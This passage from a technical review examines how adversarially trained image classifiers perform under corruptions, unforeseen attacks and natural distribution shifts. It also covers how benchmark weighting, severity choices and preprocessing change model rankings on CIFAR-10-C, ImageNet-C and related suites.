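| Snow | 0.91x − 5.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| JPEG compression | 0.90x − 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Defocus blur | 0.90x − 6.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Zoom blur | 0.88x − 8.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.87x − 8.1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Frost | 0.85x − 9.3 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Glass blur | 0.83x − 8.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
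| Motion blur | 0.81x − 7.8 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Shot noise | 0.74x + 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68x + 4.4 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Impulse noise | 0.65x + 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 0.49x − 7.4 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Contrast | 0.39x − 5.1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

A slope near 1, as for brightness, means that almost all of an improvement in robust accuracy on the original images carries over to the corrupted ones. A ten-point gain on the original images comes with a gain of about 9.8 points under brightness changes, 4.9 in fog and 3.9 under contrast changes. A model with 70% robust accuracy on the original images should have about 27% in fog and 22% under contrast changes.

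R² measures how closely models follow the line, which is separate from how much accuracy they lose. Fog has a very high R² because nearly every model does predictably badly on it. Noise lowers accuracy less on average but has the lowest R², because a few otherwise strong models fail on it.

The last two columns show a side effect of adversarial training. Among standard networks, clean accuracy predicts almost nothing about accuracy on Gaussian or shot noise. Among adversarially trained ones, it predicts both well. Li and colleagues suggest that noise hurts standard networks severely and to very different degrees, and that adversarial training reduces these differences by reducing the damage. On fog and contrast, where adversarial training increases the damage, R² is lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the standard ones. (The standard figures come from an earlier study by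 Miller and colleagues, who transformed the accuracies before fitting, so the comparison is only rough.)

For the average over all 15 corruptions without an attack, the line for the adversarially trained L-infinity models is

$$\text{corruption accuracy}\approx 0.93\times\text{clean accuracy}-2.6,$$

with an R² of 0.98. The standard network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, for which this line predicts a corruption accuracy of 85.6%. It actually scores 73.46%, about 12 points lower. Adversarially trained networks are therefore much better on corruptions than one would expect from their clean accuracy, and their main handicap is that this accuracy is usually lower.

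Li and colleagues also tested whether robust accuracy on the original images predicts accuracy on corrupted images that haven't been attacked. On CIFAR-10 it hardly does, with an R² of 0.18 for the L-infinity models and 0.23 for the L2 models. For the L-infinity models on impulse noise, the R² is 0.00. A researcher can therefore estimate a model's CIFAR-10-C accuracy closely from its clean accuracy, but learns little about it from its robust accuracy. This applies only to comparisons among models trained at the same radius, and doesn't conflict with the finding that adversarial training at a small radius helps.

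On ImageNet, the same R² is 0.87. A likely reason is that the most robust ImageNet models in the survey also tend to have the highest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy varies more from method to method.

RobustBench had reported a linear relation between original and shifted robustness, but only for three shifts and 39 models, according to the OODRobustBench project page. The larger survey is more convincing, though its high R² values depend partly on including weak models. When Li and colleagues kept only models whose clean and robust accuracies totaled at least 140 points, R² for robust accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.32 on Gaussian noise, from 0.81 to 0.20 on impulse noise and from 0.92 to 0.35 on contrast. It stayed at 0.93 on JPEG compression.

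Some of the decline is expected because R² tends to fall when the models compared are more alike. But the public models also use more varied training methods than the models Li and colleagues trained, and all the severe failures on noise occurred among the public models. The original score is therefore a poor substitute for testing on noise or contrast when choosing between two leading models.

Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. Its predicted robust accuracy under dataset shift is 66% for CIFAR-10 L-infinity, 71% for CIFAR-10 L2 and 43% for ImageNet. They argue from this that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. The conclusion may be right, but the L-infinity prediction extends a line well beyond the best observed model, whose robust accuracy on the original images is about 71%.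 The prediction also includes tests, such as the strongest contrast change, on which the attacker can erase much of the picture. These predictions are best read as describing the current trend.

### Models that depart from the trend

The clearest failure is a network trained with helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a method meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 60.98% on the original images, but falls by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, 43 on those with impulse noise and 38 on those with shot noise. When an attacker alters images that already have Gaussian noise, the network classifies only about 15% of them correctly.

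The overall score barely reflects the HAT network's extra losses on noise. The network's robust accuracy under dataset shift is 35.1%, compared with the fitted line's prediction of about 38.1%. The extra losses on the three noise corruptions total about 81 points, but each corruption counts for only one thirtieth of the score, so together they lower it by about 2.7 points. A user whose camera produces noisy pictures would need the results for each corruption.

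Three of the four public HAT networks on RobustBench don't show this failure, including a smaller one that was also trained on synthetic data, so the method itself doesn't seem to be at fault. Li and colleagues think the cause is specific to the fourth network's implementation or training run.

Li and colleagues found a more consistent problem in adversarially trained models that used AutoAugment or IDBH, two schemes that apply varied image operations during training. These models also lost unusual amounts of robust accuracy under noise, while models with other augmentation schemes did not. This is surprising because Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved accuracy on noisy images in networks that otherwise had standard training and were not under attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is an operation shared only by AutoAugment and IDBH, but they have not identified it.

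The effect is large enough to change how augmentation schemes rank. With a WideResNet-34-10, IDBH gave a robust accuracy of 55.56% on the original images, compared with 54.18% for TrivialAugment, a simpler scheme. Under dataset shift, the two were nearly equal, at 32.99% and 32.94%. AutoAugment was ahead of TrivialAugment on the original images, at 55.10%, but slightly behind it under dataset shift, at 32.17%.

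To compare models on the same scale, Li and colleagues subtract the score that the line predicts from the score a model achieves:

$$R'(f)=R_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{orig}}(f)\big).$$

R_orig is robust accuracy on the original images and β is the fitted line. A positive result means the model does better under shift than others with the same R_orig. Most techniques change this result very little under dataset shift. In an L-infinity comparison using WideResNet-70-16, it was 0.3 points without extra data and 0.7 with either extra photographs or synthetic images. Extra data therefore helps under shift mainly by improving robustness overall.

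Methods designed for the purpose have not done much better. Variation regularisation, a defence against unforeseen attacks, scored 1.5 points above the line, but its clean accuracy was only 72.7%. Another method trained a ResNet-18 against several attacks, treating each as a separate source of data. Its robust accuracy under dataset shift was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training.

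### Unforeseen attacks on the original images

Li and colleagues also tested what they call a threat shift, in which the attack changes but the original images stay the same. Two of their six attacks, PPGD and LPA, are perceptual attacks developed by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and ReColor changes the colours of the whole picture. The other two use L-infinity and L2 limits, but with a larger radius than in training or a different norm. The six do not include the optimised fog and snow attacks that Kang and colleagues had tested.

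The table gives R² between robust accuracy under the training attack and robust accuracy under each new one for the CIFAR-10 models.

| New attack | L-infinity models | L2 models |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| L-infinity (12/255 for L-infinity models, 8/255 for L2 models) | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| L2 (0.5 for L-infinity models, 1 for L2 models) | 0.74 | 0.88 |

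For the L-infinity models, robustness at 8/255 predicts robustness at 12/255 almost perfectly, but it predicts practically nothing about robustness to LPA or StAdv. A higher place in the usual ranking is therefore weak evidence of protection against attacks that ignore norm limits, with the exception of ReColor.

The L2 results are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker L2 models, the correlations became much stronger, with R² reaching 0.9 for PPGD and over 0.7 for LPA and StAdv. The models they trained themselves followed a different linear trend from the public ones, and mixing the two groups had hidden the correlation within each.

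Threat shift lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, 42 for the CIFAR-10 L2 models, and 22 for the ImageNet models. The L2 models face an especially large change because an L-infinity attack at 8/255 can make a perturbation up to three and a half times as long as those used in their training.

Larger networks helped very little against these attacks. In one family of L-infinity models, going from a WideResNet with 36 million parameters to one with 415 million raised robust accuracy from 60.88% to 64.82% on the original images, but only from 33.63% to 33.90% under threat shift.

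Threat shift also caused the largest change of rank in the survey. Li and colleagues rank models by the average of their scores under dataset shift and threat shift. A network trained with hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's internal values and weights to a fixed length, rose from 70th on the original images to third. Its robust accuracy under the six attacks was 46.20%, about 16 points above the line. Under dataset shift, it was slightly below the line. The faulty HAT network fell from 22nd to 57th.

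The hypersphere result is promising but needs a further check, because rescaling a network's scores can cause gradient masking and the four attacks outside the norm limits ran with fixed settings. Li and colleagues don't report attacks designed specifically against this network. MMA training also had unusually good results, and they call for the same caution because it produced one of the two models on which Li and colleagues' fast attack had been unreliable.

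Training directly on perceptual attacks gave higher scores against the four attacks outside the norm limits. A ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 48.4%, compared with 19.1% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary L-infinity training. But two of the four attacks were perceptual, so the ResNet-50 had in effect trained for them and they were not unforeseen. Under dataset shift, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 16.8%.

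### Certified robustness on corrupted images

All these robust accuracies were measured with attacks, which might miss errors. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change the classifier's answer. As Li and colleagues note, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) had already examined such proofs on corrupted images for a few leading methods. They studied randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

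The certificate uses the same function as the half-space formula. Suppose the copies have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the most common class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. In practice p is a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58, enough to cover the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

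If fog makes the classifier less confident and p falls to 0.80, the radius shrinks to about 0.21. If the label is still correct, the image still counts toward ordinary accuracy but no longer counts toward certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The certificate also covers only small changes to the image the classifier receives. If that image is already foggy, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct or that it would be the same without the fog.

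### ImageNet and newer models

Many of the ImageNet models in the survey come from ARES-Bench, an earlier robustness study of ImageNet classifiers by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023). Four of the study's larger networks, all trained with L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, show how much the architecture matters.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, dataset shift |
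|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.92% | 43.62% | 14.13% |
| ViT-B | 72.84% | 45.90% | 18.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.70% | 56.02% | 21.74% |
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.26% | 21.45% |

ViT-B, a transformer, leads ResNet-152, a convolutional network, by 2.3 points without distribution shift and by 3.9 points under shift. This advantage doesn't extend to all transformers, since Swin-B does slightly worse than ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional. Some of the differences may come from network size, which ranges from 60 to 89 million parameters.

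The best ImageNet model in the survey, a larger Swin network, classified 59.82% of the original images correctly under attack, but only 23.59% after dataset shift. Improvements on the original images also carry over less than on CIFAR-10. For fog on ImageNet, the fitted slope is only about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the original images brings about one point on foggy ones. ImageNet-C uses stronger corruptions than CIFAR-10-C, which probably explains part of the difference.

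Robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images has kept rising since the survey. In May 2026, the notes of Croce and colleagues listed a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 at the top of the L-infinity ranking, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The CIFAR-10-C list of August 2025 doesn't include this model. If it follows the trend lines for earlier models, it should classify about 84.5% of corrupted images correctly without an attack and about 54% with one. Its accuracy without an attack would then be slightly above that of Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 with RLAT, and about five points below that of the same small network with AugMix added.

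The ImageNet-C corruptions may no longer be a suitable test for the newest general-purpose vision models. *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark, points out that huge collections of web images already contain blur, JPEG artefacts and most of the other ImageNet-C corruptions. A model trained on such a collection may do well because it has seen similar images. The same concern applies to adversarially trained models that use extra photographs from the web, including some of the strongest on RobustBench, though the extra data could also help them by raising clean accuracy.

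## How the choice of corruptions and scores changes the result

The CIFAR-10-C average weights all fifteen corruption types equally, so the three noise corruptions together get a fifth of the weight and fog gets a fifteenth. No principle determines these shares, and different weights can change which of two classifiers looks more robust when they do well on different corruptions.

### One set of results, four averages

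Kireev and colleagues published results for each corruption, so anyone can recompute the average with different weights. The table does this for six of their ResNet-18s. The "equal groups" score is the mean of the four group averages for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. The breakdown by corruption doesn't include plain L-infinity training. The closest substitute is AdvProp, which trains on a mixture of clean images and L-infinity attacks.

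| Training | All 15 | Without noise | Equal groups | Fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 82.5% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 70.5% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.5 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 56.0% |
| AdvProp (L-infinity) | 82.9% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Gaussian noise, all images | 80.5% | 79.4% | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| Gaussian noise, half of images | 85.0% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 72.5% |

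All five alternatives to standard training beat it on the full set of corruptions but do worse on fog and contrast. Two of them also do worse when noise is left out. L2 training at the usual radius of 0.5 is 4.8 points ahead of standard training across all 15 corruptions but 1.6 points behind across the 12 that aren't noise. Training with noise added to every image goes from 5.9 points ahead to 0.7 behind.

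The L2 network with radius 0.1 is less sensitive to how the corruptions are weighted. It still leads standard training by 3.7 points when the noise corruptions are left out. Standard training would catch up only if fog and contrast together made up half of the total weight, instead of 13%. At radius 0.5, a share of about 26% would be enough, which seems plausible for a camera in a foggy harbour.

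The order among the alternatives changes too. AdvProp trails the L2 network with radius 0.1 by half a point on all 15 corruptions and leads it by a point without noise. (AdvProp's fifteen results actually average 83.2%, not the printed 82.9%, so at least one of them must be too high. If the whole error lies outside the noise group, its lead without noise shrinks to half a point.)

Weighting each group equally, instead of each corruption, makes the imbalance slightly worse. The noise group has three corruptions and the others have four, so noise's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 25%, and the lead of L2 training at radius 0.1 grows from 8.8 points to 10.

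The weights given to the corruptions can also determine how a researcher trains the network. In the L2 sweep, accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every step as the radius grows from 0 to 1, from 88.5% to 54.1% on fog and from 76.4% to 44.0% on contrast. If only those two corruptions counted, the best radius would be zero, which means no adversarial training.

### Fifteen types or nineteen

Papers that use the same files may still average over different sets of corruptions. Kireev and colleagues average over the main 15 types. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) averages over 19, adding the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning. The paper's method, mentioned earlier, beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.57 points (76.73% to 76.16%).

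The four extra types are slightly easier than the rest, at least for adversarially trained networks. Kireev and colleagues report accuracies on them of 86.6% for L-infinity training, 86.9% for L2 training and 87.1% for RLAT, their perceptual method. Including them would raise the three networks' averages by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.57-point lead. The lead is a fair comparison, because that study tests all its networks on the same 19 types. But a reader who compared 76.73% with a 15-type average from another paper could easily rank two methods in the wrong order.

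The choice of score matters in the same study. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compare five ResNet-18s, all adversarially trained at 8/255, which rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. The new method has a clean accuracy of 84.63%, against 83.78% for ordinary adversarial training, and this lead of 0.85 points is larger than its lead on corrupted images. Ordinary training loses slightly less accuracy between clean and corrupted images, 7.62 points against 7.90. Hypersphere embedding has the smallest drop, 7.08 points, but ranks fourth of the five in accuracy on corrupted images. The new method may therefore be a better classifier overall without being any more resistant to corruption.

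### Mild and strong corruptions

The usual average also gives the five severities equal weight. On ImageNet-100-C, that choice decides whether L-infinity training helps. These are the results by severity from Kireev and colleagues:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.9% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 70.6% | 57.9% | 46.5% | 36.2% | 27.4% |
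| L2 adversarial | 70.1% | 58.3% | 47.8% | 37.0% | 27.9% |
| Fast PAT | 61.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 36.6% | 29.1% |

L-infinity training trails standard training at the three milder severities but leads at the two stronger ones, and it leads by 0.2 points overall. Mild corruptions are probably more common than severe ones in most uses. If the severities were weighted 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from mildest to most severe, L-infinity training would be 0.2 points behind. Neither gap is large enough to mean much, so the safest reading is that the two methods tie on average and differ in which corruptions they fail on.

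Fast PAT has low clean accuracy and ranks last at severity 1, more than nine points behind standard training. But it ranks first at severity 5, where the standard network's higher accuracy on clean images matters much less.

The same thing happens on CIFAR-10-C on a smaller scale. AdvProp, which keeps more clean accuracy, leads L2 training by 0.4 points at severity 1 and trails it by 2.3 points at severity 5. However, L2 training beats standard training at all five severities.

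These severity results are averages over the 15 corruption types, some of which show opposite trends. Raising the severity makes adversarial training look better on average, but on fog and contrast, the lead of Ford and colleagues' standard network over the adversarially trained one grew as severity rose.

### A test with occlusion, translation and rotation

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. They listed 17 candidate perturbations drawn from industrial uses such as video surveillance and production lines, then shortened the list in two steps.

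They first dropped JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding pixel values to fewer levels) because a standard network retained over 97% of its clean accuracy under them. They then dropped near-duplicates. A network trained on any one of three noises retained at least 96% of its clean accuracy on the other two, so they kept only Gaussian noise. The four blurs behaved similarly, so they kept only defocus blur, which left ten corruptions in total.

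Laugros and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes: bird, dog, insect, primate and fish. They trained some of the networks on attacked images as well as clean ones, using a different attack for each. The attack radius varied at random from about 1/255 to 13/255. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

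| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Networks trained on three other attacks had means of 0.84 or 0.85. A network trained on all ten corruptions resisted attacks no better than the standard network, and both misclassified almost every image under PGD. Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent.

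"Independent" seems the wrong word for the first half of that evidence, because adversarial training had large effects on individual corruptions that happened to cancel out in the unweighted mean. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as they do in ImageNet-C, the ten corruptions would have a total weight of 15, and the means would be 0.83 for standard training and 0.88 for adversarial training. How often each test counts noise and blur could explain a good part of the disagreement over whether adversarial training helps with corruptions.

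Dropping JPEG compression also affected the result. JPEG compression barely reduced accuracy on these larger photographs, but on CIFAR-10-C it lowers a standard network's accuracy by about 16 points, and L2 training at radius 0.1 recovers 11 of them. Like relative mCE, the scores do not reflect any clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned their check for near-duplicates into a number. Take two corruptions, c₁ and c₂, and train three identical networks: m₁ with c₁ added to half of its training images, m₂ with c₂ added to half, and a standard one with neither. Write R for a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

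$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The numerator of the left-hand fraction measures how much training on c₁ helps with c₂. The denominator measures how much training on c₂ itself helps. The right-hand fraction swaps the two corruptions. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and a score of 0 means that, on balance, neither helps with the other.

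In the 2019 results, the standard network scored 0.74 on motion blur and 0.61 on defocus blur. Training on defocus blur raised the motion blur score to 0.94, and training on motion blur raised it to 0.99, so the left-hand fraction is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. In the other direction, training on motion blur raised the defocus blur score to 0.90, and training on defocus blur raised it to 0.98, which gives 0.29/0.37 ≈ 0.78. The overlap is about 0.79. The same calculation gives 1.00 for Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, so a benchmark that contains both effectively counts one corruption twice.

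The score becomes unreliable when a corruption barely lowers the standard network's accuracy. Training on such a corruption can't improve accuracy on it much, so the score's denominator is close to zero and small random differences between training runs can change the score a lot.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using ImageNet-100 and two architectures, and got similar results from both. The noises overlapped strongly with each other, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped. They then split ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. The next table gives the corruption errors of five ResNet-50s, on the scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

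| Training | Overlapping eight | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| With stylized images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise training | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method gained at least about twice as much on the eight overlapping corruptions as on the other seven. Adversarial noise training gained 21 points on the eight and 5 on the other seven. It beats AugMix on ImageNet-C as a whole, but AugMix is three points better on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues attribute the pattern directly to the benchmark's imbalance, because researchers had used ImageNet-C to evaluate several of these methods. That is plausible, but noise and blur may also simply be easier to fix.

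The last two columns cover border and obstruction, two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Border paints over a strip 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the picture, which can hide almost two thirds of a 224-pixel image. Obstruction covers a random square 50 to 120 pixels wide. Three of the four methods did worse than standard training on both. DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by an altered image-processing network, was the best of the five on ImageNet-C and the worst on border and obstruction.

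Under the same split, Kireev and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network averages 66.8% on the eight overlapping corruptions, and their adversarially trained L2 network at radius 0.1 averages 83.4%. On the other seven, the averages are 83.6% and 83.4%, so all of the L2 network's average gain comes from the overlapping group. Within the other seven, it gained 11 points on JPEG compression and six on frost, but lost 13 on contrast and 11 on fog. If JPEG compression were grouped with the texture-damaging corruptions, the L2 network would be two points behind on the remaining six. The overlaps come from larger images and stronger corruptions, so the split may not be quite right for CIFAR-10-C, but the noises and blurs would probably cluster there too.

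### What a balanced set looks like

Laugros and colleagues suggested adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with nothing already there. Their follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), relaxes this rule. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and described each by its 40 overlapping scores. A clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar scores, and they settled on six categories. Five have a fairly clear meaning (spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

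To check their categories, they tested 21 ImageNet networks on all 40 corruptions. Across the networks, the accuracy drops from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different ones. By this standard, ImageNet-C's division into noise, blur, weather and digital is a poor guide to which corruptions affect classifiers similarly. For example, contrast is in the digital group with JPEG compression, but its effect is much more like that of fog.

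A balanced set takes the same number of corruptions from every category. Laugros and colleagues drew thousands of sets at random and measured how well the drops in accuracy they caused correlated with the drops on five collections of real or hand-made images. The average correlation was 0.716 with one corruption from each of the six categories, 0.740 with two and 0.748 with three. Including more than one corruption per category is therefore useful, provided that every category has the same number. When they swapped corruptions to unbalance the twelve-corruption sets, while keeping at least one from every category, the correlation fell gradually from 0.740 to 0.680.

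### Stored images and preprocessing

Two groups can test the same network on the same corruptions at the same severities and still get different scores. One reason is that some researchers use the stored corrupted images, as Kireev and colleagues did, while others corrupt images in memory during the test, as Ford and colleagues did. On ImageNet-C, the two methods give noticeably different results, probably because the stored images are JPEG-compressed, which can weaken fine noise. CIFAR-10-C stores plain pixel values, so the only differences should come from random draws, rounding and software versions.

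Preprocessing can also change how models rank. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so test programs usually resize each one to 256 pixels and keep the central 224. ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels square, but until May 2022 RobustBench applied the same step to them, which enlarged every image and discarded about 23% of its area. The enlargement may also have smoothed the noise a little. Croce and colleagues report that the top two models on the ImageNet corruption list changed places when they removed the step.

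Differences in how results are recorded can produce gaps of the same size. Kireev and colleagues give Fast PAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as 80.6% in their main results and 82.4% in their breakdown by severity. This 1.8-point difference is larger than many of the improvements papers report.

### Do corruption scores predict performance on natural shifts?

Most people who use these benchmarks hope that a good score on artificial corruptions will carry over to real changes in the images, such as those that come with a new camera or unfamiliar scenes.

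Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found little support for that hope. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Some natural shifts consisted of newly collected photographs, such as ImageNet-V2, which was collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Others consisted of video frames.

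Like Li and colleagues in their later survey, they separated robustness from general accuracy by measuring how far each model lay above a trend line, here fitted to standard models. By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

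Adversarially trained models did have one success. On two video collections, Taori and colleagues took sets of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each model on the frame it found hardest. Adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the trend on one collection and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because the test, like adversarial training, uses the worst case among small changes. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had lost so much accuracy in general that they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s on the hardest frames.

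Laugros and colleagues are more optimistic, because they found that some selections of corruptions predict accuracy drops under natural shifts better than others. The table gives the correlation across their 21 networks between the accuracy drop on each natural test set and the drop on a corruption benchmark. The balanced sets have 18 corruptions, three from each category.

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Balanced sets |
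|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The balanced sets predict three of the five test sets clearly better, and not only because of their size, since balanced sets of just six corruptions averaged 0.716. ImageNet-C predicts ImageNet-V2 clearly better, but Laugros and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly for standard models, as Taori and colleagues found. A benchmark that mostly tracks general accuracy could therefore predict ImageNet-V2 very well and still predict accuracy on drawings poorly. ImageNet-P, the set of gradually changing sequences, showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.920 for ImageNet-V2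 and 0.437 for ImageNet-R.

The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues asked whether networks that beat the accuracy predicted from their clean accuracy on corrupted images also do so on natural shifts. Laugros and colleagues correlated the raw drops in accuracy, which depend partly on how good each network is overall. They say the clean accuracies are comparable, but the 21 networks range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data, so some of the correlation may come from overall quality. Only one of the 21 had ordinary L-infinity adversarial training, so the better correlations provide very little evidence about adversarially trained classifiers.

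Results from Kireev and colleagues on ImageNet-100 fit the pessimistic view. Adversarial noise training raised accuracy from 47.5% to 57.7% on corrupted images, but only from 33.2% to 33.3% on ImageNet-R. AugMix gained almost five points on corruptions and lost 1.7 on ImageNet-R. Training on stylized images gained 6.2 points on corruptions and also 1.9 on ImageNet-R, perhaps because stylized photographs resemble the renditions in that dataset.

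Corruption tests seem more reliable when the real change resembles the synthetic one. Kireev and colleagues and Laugros and colleagues both cite earlier work in which networks that were more robust to synthetic blur were also more robust to naturally blurred photographs. A good result on the blur corruptions is therefore some evidence that a network will handle blur from a shaky camera, but much weaker evidence that it will handle sketches or unusual backgrounds.

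### 3D Common Corruptions and other newer suites

Some newer suites try to make the corruptions more realistic. ImageNet-C ignores depth, so its fog covers near objects as thickly as distant ones. 3D Common Corruptions, which Kar and colleagues published in 2022, uses the scene's geometry. With an estimate of how far away each point is, a program can make fog thicken with distance or blur the background while keeping the foreground sharp.

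Croce and colleagues added the ImageNet version to RobustBench in May 2022. It has 12 corruption types at five severities: near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, 3D fog, low light, flash, sensor noise, bit errors, reduced colour levels and two kinds of video compression. They wanted more realistic corruptions and a way to check whether existing models had overfitted to ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C-bar serves a similar purpose for small images, and LAION-C for models trained on huge web collections.

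A more realistic set of corruptions can still be unbalanced. Four of the 12 types are blurs, a slightly larger share than in ImageNet-C, and none are occlusions or rotations. Three types change the light or obscure the scene (fog, flash and low light), and adversarially trained networks might do badly on these, as they do on ordinary fog. When RobustBench added the new results, it kept sorting models by their ImageNet-C scores, so the new results didn't affect the ranking.
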